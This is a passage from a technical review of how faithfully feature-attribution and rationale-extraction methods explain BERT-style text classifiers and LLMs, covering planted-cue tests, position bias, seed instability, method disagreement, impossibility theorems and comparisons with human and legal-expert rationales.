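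The fourth step is essential because a classifier may not use a token that is present in the text. In the experiments, the BERT classifiers trained on mixed data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on every test set with cues, and those trained on the original data were 50 per cent accurate. Since the cue's label is unrelated to the rest of the text, a classifier influenced by "superb" would often have been wrong.

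Bastings and colleagues also used two harder cues. In the token-in-context cue, A and B indicate their labels only if a third artificial token is present. In the ordered-pair cue, A and B are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label. For these cues, some ordinary texts also contain one of the artificial tokens alone and keep their original labels, so the classifier cannot treat every text with an artificial token as a special case.

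The main measure is precision, the share of a cue's $k$ tokens that the method ranks in its top $k$. For a one-token cue, this is how often the method ranks the cue first. For a two-token cue, a method that always ranks one token first and the other below second scores 0.5.

### Which methods found the cue

This table gives the precision for BERT on three datasets. Each cell lists the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The Toxicity dataset contains comments from Wikipedia:

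| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
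| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

The length of a token's plain gradient identifies planted cues almost perfectly, although other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. The mean of the same 768 numbers works badly because positive and negative values cancel. For example, a gradient of (0.5, −0.5) has a length of 0.71 but a mean of 0. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why a concurrent study, which used means, found single-token cues in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

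LIME finds nearly all the single-token cues but misses many of the two-token cues, so a test with only single tokens would have overrated it. Using 100 altered copies of each text instead of 3,000 also lowers its precision for ordered pairs in IMDB from 0.71 to 0.44.

Integrated gradients depends heavily on its baseline. With a baseline of zeros, its precision was identical to that of gradient times input in every column. The results also depend on whether the method explains the label's score or its probability. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the score lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.80 for single tokens in IMDB. Increasing the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

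These rankings don't carry over to other architectures. On an LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token cue, while the length of the gradient scored only about 0.5 on the two-token cues. In Toxicity, a reader would have to go through an average of 26 tokens in the gradient's ranking to find both parts of a cue in context.

The plain gradient's success on BERT also conflicts with the deletion results of Madsen and colleagues, where it did much worse than integrated gradients on SST-2. The plain gradient's lack of a sign probably explains part of the difference, since the sign matters in a deletion test but hardly matters when a planted cue alone decides the label.

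A method that misses a planted cue is hard to trust with subtler evidence, but finding the cue is only weak evidence that a method works on ordinary text. The artificial tokens had no meaning in BERT's pretraining and predict the label perfectly. In our review, the evidence is spread over "thin", "but", "acting" and "superb", and each word can mean something different in other contexts. Bastings and colleagues limit their conclusion to developers who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's label. They also report a single training run for each classifier.

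*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a scoring method designed to find shortcuts by how they change a model's attention. It identifies the attention heads that matter for the shortcut, then divides their effect on the label among the input tokens. The quality of the scores is therefore limited by the choice of heads.

### When there is nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, studied the opposite case, in which the training data contain no signal. They generated texts of 20 tokens in random order, such as sequences of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on these texts with ten random seeds each, and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in every test text.

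Nothing in the data favours one position, so each of the 20 should come first about equally often. The researchers measured how far the actual distribution was from an even one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This table gives their results for BERT followed by ModernBERT:

| Method | "table", "the" and full stops | Full stops and commas | Assorted punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
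| Gradient × input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Average of all six methods | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.06 |

The plain gradient has the strongest position bias in all but one column, and in ModernBERT this bias often falls on the first token. ModernBERT has less position bias than BERT overall but more lexical bias, which is a preference for particular tokens wherever they occur. On the assorted punctuation, for instance, its average lexical bias was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for BERT.

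So the method that found planted cues best is also the one with the strongest preferences when there is nothing to find. Both results can be true. A decisive cue may produce such a large gradient that any preference for the first position hardly matters, whereas with weak evidence the preference could determine the ranking. Ordinary reviews probably lie somewhere in between. (The two studies may also have turned gradients into scores differently.)

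A position bias may come from the classifier rather than from an error by the importance method. Even a classifier trained on random labels might depend more on the first token than on the others, and a faithful method should then rank that token highest. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the measure combines the model's bias with the method's. But the methods gave different distributions for the same classifiers, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods.

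Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method on the assorted punctuation, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot detect the bias. But this result was almost inevitable, because they again used the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. When labels are random, the correct label's probability averages about one half, whether or not the input is complete.

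Another test used real sentences. Classifiers had to detect causal relations in three-sentence texts, where either all three sentences expressed one or none did. Each set of three appeared in all six orders, so if one sentence had the strongest signal, a method that followed it would choose each position equally often. For BERT, the methods were biased towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. For ModernBERT, they showed almost no position bias in those texts, while in causal texts the bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. The classifiers had an F1 above 0.98, so position bias also occurs with models that have learned their task.

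### The same method on differently seeded classifiers

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested whether classifiers that differ only in their random seed produce the same rationales. They added a small classification network to each of four encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, and gave that network different random starting values in each of two training runs. On four datasets, the two resulting classifiers agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of the labels.

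Zafar and colleagues compared the top 25 per cent of tokens for texts where both classifiers predicted the same label. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either set. In one film review, each classifier's rationale had six tokens, but only "at" and "yarn" appeared in both, so the overlap was 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent. One rationale included "coloring" and "substance", while the other included "heart" and "suspense". Random selection would give an overlap of about 14 per cent.

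They also compared a trained classifier with an "untrained" one, which had the same encoder but random values in the classification network. This table gives the average overlap over all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
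| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 56 per cent means the two rationales share roughly 70 per cent of their tokens. This test is fairly lenient, because the runs started from the same pretrained encoder and fine-tuned at most its last two layers. Fine-tuning every layer might produce larger differences.

The second column is more worrying because the gradient's word rankings for a trained classifier match those for a classifier that cannot do the task as closely as they match those for its twin. Much of the ranking must therefore come from the text and the shared encoder, and little from what the classification network learned. KernelSHAP clearly distinguishes the two cases. Zafar and colleagues also scored integrated gradients by vector length, which removes the sign, so their results for that method may not apply to the usual summed version.

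Zafar and colleagues expected nearly identical rationales because the two trained classifiers are almost equivalent. But two classifiers can agree on a label for different reasons. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", one might rely mainly on the first word and the other on the second, and both rationales would be faithful. Zafar and colleagues suggest such redundancy as a possible cause. The instability still matters to anyone drawing conclusions about the data, because a classifier may rely on "heart" and "suspense" in only one training run.

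Their second objection is less convincing. Even on untrained classifiers, deleting the words that a method ranked highest changed the label sooner than deleting random words. For BERT on SST-2, changing the label required deleting 26 per cent of the tokens when KernelSHAP ranked them and 49 per cent when they were chosen at random. A faithful method should produce this result, because an untrained classifier also responds to some words more than others.

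### Different methods on the same classifier

If all the methods explain the same classifier, differences between them can't come from the training run. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the word rankings that six methods produced for DistilBERT. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

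On SST-2, $\tau$ was 0.05 between attention rollout and integrated gradients, so they ordered only about 52 or 53 per cent of word pairs the same way. LIME and integrated gradients reached 0.29. Closely related methods agreed most, such as integrated gradients and a version of SHAP derived from it, at 0.50. On pairs of questions from Quora, LIME and DeepLIFT had a $\tau$ of 0.003. The methods agreed considerably better when explaining an LSTM.

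Some of this disagreement is harmless. The measure gives the order of "the" and "is" as much weight as the order of "superb" and "thin", so two methods can have a low $\tau$ and still produce the same short rationale. Kamp found in earlier work that methods often choose different words from the same phrase. Signed and unsigned scores are also bound to differ, because only signed scores distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.

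Jain and Wallace started the practice of judging attention by its correlation with other importance scores. Neely and colleagues use their results to argue against this practice, since none of the other methods can serve as the standard if they hardly agree with one another. That argument seems right. They propose instead trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task, but this would select for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

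Kamp and colleagues offer some support for taking a majority vote among methods. In their artificial data, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of dataset and model, and the strongest lexical bias in four. Part of this pattern follows from how the measures are defined. If most methods are close to an even distribution, the one furthest from the others will usually be furthest from an even distribution too. Methods with a common design can also make the same mistakes. In the planted-cue test on BERT, a vote among gradient times input, several versions of integrated gradients and the plain gradient could easily have gone against the only one of them that worked reliably.

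### Texts from another domain

Companies often apply a classifier to texts unlike those it was trained on. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on one set of reviews and tested it on others, for example training on Yelp business reviews and testing on film reviews. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often improved on the new reviews, although the researchers had expected rationales to become less faithful.

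They consider these improvements misleading because the scores of random words rose too. For the classifier trained on Yelp, attention multiplied by its gradient had a sufficiency (adjusted so that higher is better) of 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on SST. The sufficiency of random words rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead over them shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. In other cases, some methods did worse than random words. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments labelled grocery reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for attention and 0.25 for DeepLIFT.

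Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method in a new domain only if it beats random selection, preferably by a large margin. Comparing with random selection doesn't always remove the improvement seen in a new domain. For the classifier trained on SST, attention multiplied by its gradient beat random selection in comprehensiveness by 0.20 on SST and by 0.31 on IMDB. IMDB's texts are also much longer, so it is hard to attribute the change to the domain alone.

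The highlighted words changed with the training data in an understandable way. In "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", the highlights fell on "delicious" for a classifier trained on groceries, and on "good" and "would recommend" for two trained on music products. These highlights may well be faithful, since a classifier that rarely saw "delicious" in training is less likely to rely on it.

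They also tested classifiers that see only selected words. In 9 of 12 transfers between domains, the F1 of a jointly trained selector with LSTMs did not differ significantly from that of an LSTM given the full text. This offers limited reassurance, because with five runs per model a moderate loss can easily fail to reach significance, and the full-text model sometimes did very poorly itself, with an F1 of 41.0 from IMDB to Yelp. Results for FRESH with BERT varied more. Using attention multiplied by its gradient, it matched the full-text model from SST to Yelp (88.1 against 87.9) but fell far behind from Yelp to SST (59.3 against 86.8).

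One result suggests that stability is not always good. Integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked a text's words similarly whether the BERT classifier had trained on the text's domain or another, yet FRESH was least accurate with their rationales. Chrysostomou and Aletras infer that less stable rankings depend less on misleading patterns learned in training. The stable rankings may instead depend too little on what the classifier learned, as the gradient's rankings seemed to when Zafar and colleagues compared trained classifiers with untrained ones.

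### What importance scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these problems have no general solution. Their theorem concerns a person who wants to know how a model's output would change if one input feature changed a little, and who has only the importance scores to go on. It applies under these conditions:

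- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- The scores are linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take many values, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the person is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

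SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem states that any test based on such scores satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where the two terms are the lowest rates of correct answers over all models of each kind, for example models whose output rises with the feature and models whose output falls. Tossing a coin already gives a sum of 1.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, say the amount of praise in a review. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual amount be 1, and compare

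$$f(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires the score for praise to be 1 for both. But at $x=1$, more praise raises $f$ and lowers $g$, since their slopes there are 1 and −1. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which function produced it. Two models can also behave identically near the actual input but receive different scores because they differ at the baseline.

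A positive SHAP value doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns guarantees for every possible model, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks, so they also considered averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. In experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text classifiers.

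The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change but can fail for larger ones. On the image data, it did no better than guessing. On some tabular data, gradients and LIME did much better than SHAP and integrated gradients.

Running the model on enough altered inputs will always answer a precisely defined question. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model with limited slopes is sensitive to a small change in any of ten features, finding over 90 per cent of real effects with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

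The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a word, because a word's presence has only two values. Importance scores can still be a poor guide to the effect of deletion, as the earlier Shapley values for "superb" and "brilliant" show. Running the classifier without each word in turn, and then without both, measures that effect directly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that separate scores for each feature cannot represent even very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, although a score for the whole group can. Bastings and colleagues' ordered pair shows why this could matter for text. Neither A nor B means anything without the other, so a developer who saw a high score for each token would know where to look but not that their order determines the label.

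## Comparing extracted rationales with human ones

When researchers plant cues in a text, they know which words a rationale should include. Ordinary texts have no such known answer, so most papers on rationales report how well a method's choices agree with the words that people marked. This comparison takes little work, because annotators mark a dataset once and anyone can then score any method on it without running further tests on the classifier.

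### What agreement is good for

Someone who checks a prediction needs words that make sense as a reason for it. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) points out that a person who inspects the evidence can often correct the mistake when a model finds the right evidence but misinterprets it, while correction is much harder when the model misses the evidence. For example, if a classifier labeled "The acting is anything but superb" as positive and highlighted "anything but superb", a reader would see the error at once, whereas a highlight on "The" would not help.

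Agreement can also show whether a classifier uses the evidence people expect, but only if another test has already shown the rationales are faithful. If a method has done well on planted cues and deletion tests for a particular classifier, and its rationales match the annotators' words, the classifier probably relies on those words. If they don't match, the developer has a reason to look for a shortcut. Without the other tests, low agreement might just mean the method is bad.

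### Right for a wrong reason

Suppose the members of a film site called CineFan mostly review films they love, and each of their reviews ends with the site's name. A classifier trained on these reviews, along with others from elsewhere, could learn that "CineFan" means "positive". It then gives our review, with "CineFan" at the end, a probability of 0.90. Two methods explain the prediction, and an annotator has marked "acting is superb" (all figures are invented):

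| Rationale | Token F1 | Probability of "positive" without it |
|---|---|---|
| acting is superb | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| CineFan | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Ranking the two methods by agreement with the annotator puts them in the wrong order. The label is correct, so the classifier's accuracy on reviews from the same sources doesn't reveal the problem either. A developer who chose the first method would see sensible highlights until the classifier was run on reviews from another site.

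Real classifiers can also be nearly as accurate when trained without the words that experts mark. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied pathology reports in which specialists had highlighted the words that identify where a cancer began. In one experiment, they trained two classifiers on reports without the highlighted words and tested them on complete reports. The better classifier was 90.0 per cent accurate, the same as after training on complete reports. The other was 88.1 per cent accurate, compared with 88.5 per cent after training on complete reports. Training on only the highlighted words gave 78.0 and 80.1 per cent.

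These classifiers may have based their correct labels on good evidence. The highlights covered only about 4 per cent of the words, and a report may well name the affected organ several times, so other mentions could also support the label. Because a classifier can reach the expert's conclusion from different words, a correct label is no evidence that it used the same ones.

### Does training on human rationales help?

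Metzner and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the highlights are useful as additional training examples. Both of their classifiers use Clinical Longformer, an encoder for long medical texts, and the second adds an attention mechanism for phrases. The task has 69 possible cancer sites. As a control, they added the same number of new labelled reports instead of rationales. Each cell gives the result for the plain classifier followed by the one with phrase attention:

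| Added to 87,252 reports | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% / 90.0% | 0.567 / 0.597 |
| 96,679 rationales | 88.8% / 90.4% | 0.571 / 0.617 |
| 96,679 more reports | 90.3% / 90.8% | 0.611 / 0.625 |

The rationales helped a little, though less than the reports did. A report is roughly 40 times as long as a rationale, so the control added far more text, but the comparison still helps decide what specialists should annotate. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling new reports if the goal is accuracy, but say that marking the rationale gives the best return when specialists are already labelling a report.

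Adding fewer rationales had erratic effects. When the researchers added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites, the plain classifier's F1 for kidney cancer went from 0.521 to 0.522, 0.554 and 0.432, respectively. Keeping only rationales with good sufficiency didn't help consistently, which fits Kamp and colleagues' results.

To see whether the explanations improved, Metzner and colleagues measured how much the words with the highest attention overlapped with the human highlights in 2,446 test reports. The overlap was greatest after training on reports and rationales together. Adding more reports instead of rationales produced about as much overlap for one of the model's two attention mechanisms and less for the other. Training on rationales can therefore make attention look more like human highlighting. This doesn't show that the classifier relies more on the highlighted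 words, because attention weights are doubtful as explanations.

### When annotators disagree

People who mark the same text often choose different words. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the amount of disagreement in the annotations and $D_e$ is the amount that chance would produce. If annotators disagree in 9 per cent of comparisons and chance would produce 25 per cent, alpha is 0.64. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the ExpNet paper, Mihaila reports an alpha of 0.84 on SST-2, 0.64 on CoLA and only 0.46 on HateXplain.

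Low agreement among annotators makes human rationales an uncertain standard for comparison. Suppose three people mark our review. The first marks "superb", the second "acting is superb" and the third "but the acting is superb". A method that extracts "acting is superb" gets a token F1 of 0.50 against the first annotator, 1.00 against the second and 0.75 against the third. Most datasets keep only the words that a majority marked, which hides the disagreement and here gives the method a perfect score.

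*Disagreeing Rationales*, from May 2026, examines the effects of keeping annotators' disagreement rather than removing it. A graded rationale gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, so "superb" gets 1, "acting" and "is" get 0.67, and "but" and "the" get 0.33. Graded labels work the same way. If two of three people call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the classifier learns to predict probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

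The study uses HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians. Annotator agreement (alpha) on HateXplain was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words, compared with 0.75 and 0.62 on HateBRXplain. The average overlap between annotators (the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked) was 0.35 for the English posts and 0.67 for the Portuguese comments. An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.52, so a method that scored 0.52 against one annotator would match that annotator about as well as another person does.

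The table shows results for BERT classifiers whose training pushes one attention head towards the human rationales. Each cell gives HateXplain first and HateBRXplain second. The second column measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' labels, and the last measures how well the attention weights rank the words:

| Training signal | Accuracy on majority labels | Distance from annotators' labels (lower is better) | Token F1 | Area under precision–recall curve |
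|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels and words | 0.696 / 0.904 | 0.180 / 0.061 | 0.651 / 0.745 | 0.753 / 0.831 |
| Graded, with KL divergence as the loss | 0.684 / 0.909 | 0.120 / 0.048 | 0.681 / 0.655 | 0.798 / 0.814 |
| Graded, with another soft loss | 0.687 / 0.896 | 0.118 / 0.049 | 0.474 / 0.322 | 0.725 / 0.663 |

With graded training, the predicted probabilities reflect the annotators' disagreement much better, and accuracy barely drops. With KL divergence as the loss, the rationales agree more with human ones on HateXplain, where annotators disagree more, and less on HateBRXplain. With the other loss, they agree less on both. *Disagreeing Rationales* concludes that softer representations generally do better, but in these rows that holds more clearly for labels than for rationales. Each configuration was also trained only once.

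Token F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve would often rank the models differently, as their correlation across the configurations tested on HateXplain was only 0.50.

People still disagree when they rate finished rationales. Five people rated the plausibility of 40 rationales from 1 to 5. Their scores for the rationale for a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. They also rated faithfulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to such ratings applies here.

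### Lawyers' verdict on extracted passages

Unlike film reviews, some texts need experts to judge them. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked lawyers to assess rationales for a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

The researchers first had to build a new dataset, because earlier ones counted many cases as "no violation" although the Court had never ruled on their merits. In one training set, only 652 of 3,549 such labels were correct. The new dataset has 1,573 cases without a violation, which the researchers paired with an equal number of violation cases for the experiments. A version of BERT pretrained on legal texts reached an F1 of 0.77.

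They extracted rationales with MaRC and with Chrysostomou and Aletras's instance-specific selection, which they adapted to return several contiguous passages of at least five tokens. This table gives part of the automatic evaluation. The first two measures take the output on an empty text into account, and higher is better in every column:

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Classifier's F1 on the rationale alone |
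|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Instance-specific selection | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Namazov and colleagues describe the faithfulness scores as strong, but only MaRC's are, and its objective closely resembles the first two measures. Instance-specific selection is barely better than random on sufficiency. The tests also conflict, because when the researchers masked the same share of tokens for every method and retrained the classifier, attention did best and instance-specific selection beat MaRC.

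For the human evaluation, one lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A knew that the Court had found a violation in each case and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second lawyer, Expert B, then read only the passages that Expert A and the two methods had selected. Expert B judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. Four lawyers had developed the guidelines on twelve pilot decisions.

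Instance-specific selection failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC in seven. Expert B complained mainly that the rationales were incomprehensible. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", stray dates, or clauses that stopped just before the important fact. Expert B wrote of one set from a case involving an eviction: "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

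Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted passages, which preserved the order of events. MaRC's selections conveyed less even though they contained more text, with 168 passages and 5,183 tokens over the ten cases, compared with 91 passages and 3,959 tokens for Expert A.

Extending every fragment to a full sentence would make the rationales easier to read, but Expert B would then be judging words that the method hadn't selected. The extra context probably wouldn't be enough. In an earlier version of the study, lawyers judged individual passages from five other cases and could consult the surrounding text, but they found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of the 170 from instance-specific selection supported a violation.

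This verdict is strong evidence that these rationales would not help a lawyer, but it doesn't show that they are unfaithful. The classifier may depend on fragments and dates that mean little to a lawyer, in which case the problem is its reasoning rather than the extraction. The main evaluation also rests on one person's judgement of ten cases, all with violations. Namazov and colleagues say they couldn't run a larger study because experts would have cost thousands of euros.

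They tried three language models as cheaper judges. The highest agreement with Expert B was a kappa (an agreement measure like alpha, but for two raters) of 0.40 on whether the rationales were sufficient. With only 30 sets of passages, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so this result gives little reason to replace the lawyers.

### Words that language models name themselves

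A user can ask a large language model to classify a text and then list the words that led to its answer. This requires no gradients or other access to the model's internals. Because the list consists of input words, researchers can compare it directly with human rationales, which they can't do with a free-text explanation. But the model generates the list separately from the label, so the listed words may not be the ones that produced the label.

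Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared these lists with importance scores on e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and short biographies of medical professionals. Every method had to select as many words as people had marked. The table gives token F1 out of 100, with the score before fine-tuning on the task followed by the score after it:

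| Model and source of the rationale | e-SNLI | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, words it names | 40.1 → 35.3 | 26.2 → 26.5 | 44.1 → 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient × input | 40.5 → 42.7 | 36.4 → 39.2 | 40.1 → 45.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, words it names | 45.7 → 44.3 | 20.9 → 20.4 | 49.8 → 50.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, gradient × input | 35.4 → 46.4 | 31.0 → 38.1 | 37.8 → 35.4 |
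| Llama 3 8B, words it names | 43.1 → 30.0 | 28.8 → 32.6 | 60.0 → 59.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient × input | 44.6 → 49.2 | 35.3 → 36.3 | 45.6 → 46.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, words it names | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |

Gradient times input agreed better with human rationales in five of the nine comparisons before fine-tuning and in seven afterwards. For the biographies, the words that models name mostly agreed better, perhaps because a term like "surgical" is an obvious clue to someone's occupation.

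On FEVER, the words that the three smaller models named matched the human rationales less well than random words did. One example suggests that the models named words that identify the topic rather than the fact that settles the claim. To support a claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates took place in Alton, Illinois, annotators marked "Alton", "on", "October" and "15" in the evidence, while Mistral named "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates". Annotators also tended to mark words like "on", which probably lowers the scores of any method that selects mainly content words.

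During ten rounds of fine-tuning on FEVER, gradient times input agreed more closely with human rationales as the model's accuracy rose, with correlations between accuracy and agreement from 0.70 to 0.97. There was no consistent pattern for the words that the models generated as rationales, and for Llama 3 on e-SNLI, agreement fell as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.90). Fayyaz and colleagues infer that improving a model's classification does little for the separate task of explaining it.

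All these agreement scores were computed for the correct label, even when the model would have predicted another, so they don't show how models explain their mistakes. To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues used the predicted label, masked the selected words and checked whether the prediction changed. They concluded that importance scores were more faithful than the words that models named. They warned that poor classification can make this test uninformative. A model that gives every text the same label will keep giving it whichever words are masked, so all methods look equally bad. This was a risk here because the open models were close to random guessing on e-SNLI and FEVER before fine-tuning.

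Brandl and Eberle (2024) made a similar comparison on sentiment classification (in English, Danish and Italian), forced labour detection and claim verification. The attribution methods tended to mark structural and formatting tokens, which human annotators would hardly ever choose. One likely reason is that a text generator assigns probabilities to its whole vocabulary, not just to a fixed set of labels. The prompt's layout makes a label likely to come next, so it affects the probability of "positive" even if it doesn't affect the choice between "positive" and "negative".

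Suppose we ask a language model to label our review, and the prompt ends with "Answer:" (the probabilities are invented):

| Prompt | "positive" | "negative" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Without "Answer:" | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Without "superb" | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

Removing "Answer:" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.60, and removing "superb" lowers it by 0.55. A method that explains this probability would rank "Answer:" first, even though without it "positive" is still ten times as likely as "negative". Explaining the difference between the two labels' scores would largely avoid the problem. A BERT classifier with two labels doesn't have this form of the problem, because its two probabilities always add to one.

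Separators can also collect information from the rest of the text, as De Cao and colleagues suggested for BERT's [SEP] token, so attention to a separator may be indirect attention to "superb". In both cases, low agreement with people doesn't mean the method is wrong about the model. Excluding everything outside the review before ranking words would raise agreement without changing what the model relies on.

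*Mind the Gap*, from 2025, tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The words the models picked as rationales largely matched human judgement but did not fully reflect how the models reached their decisions. The study also had the models write counterfactuals, which are edited texts that should receive a different label. For our review, a model might change the acting from "superb" to "dull" to make the label negative. A user can check a counterfactual by giving the edited text back to the model, and some of the counterfactuals did not change the model's prediction.
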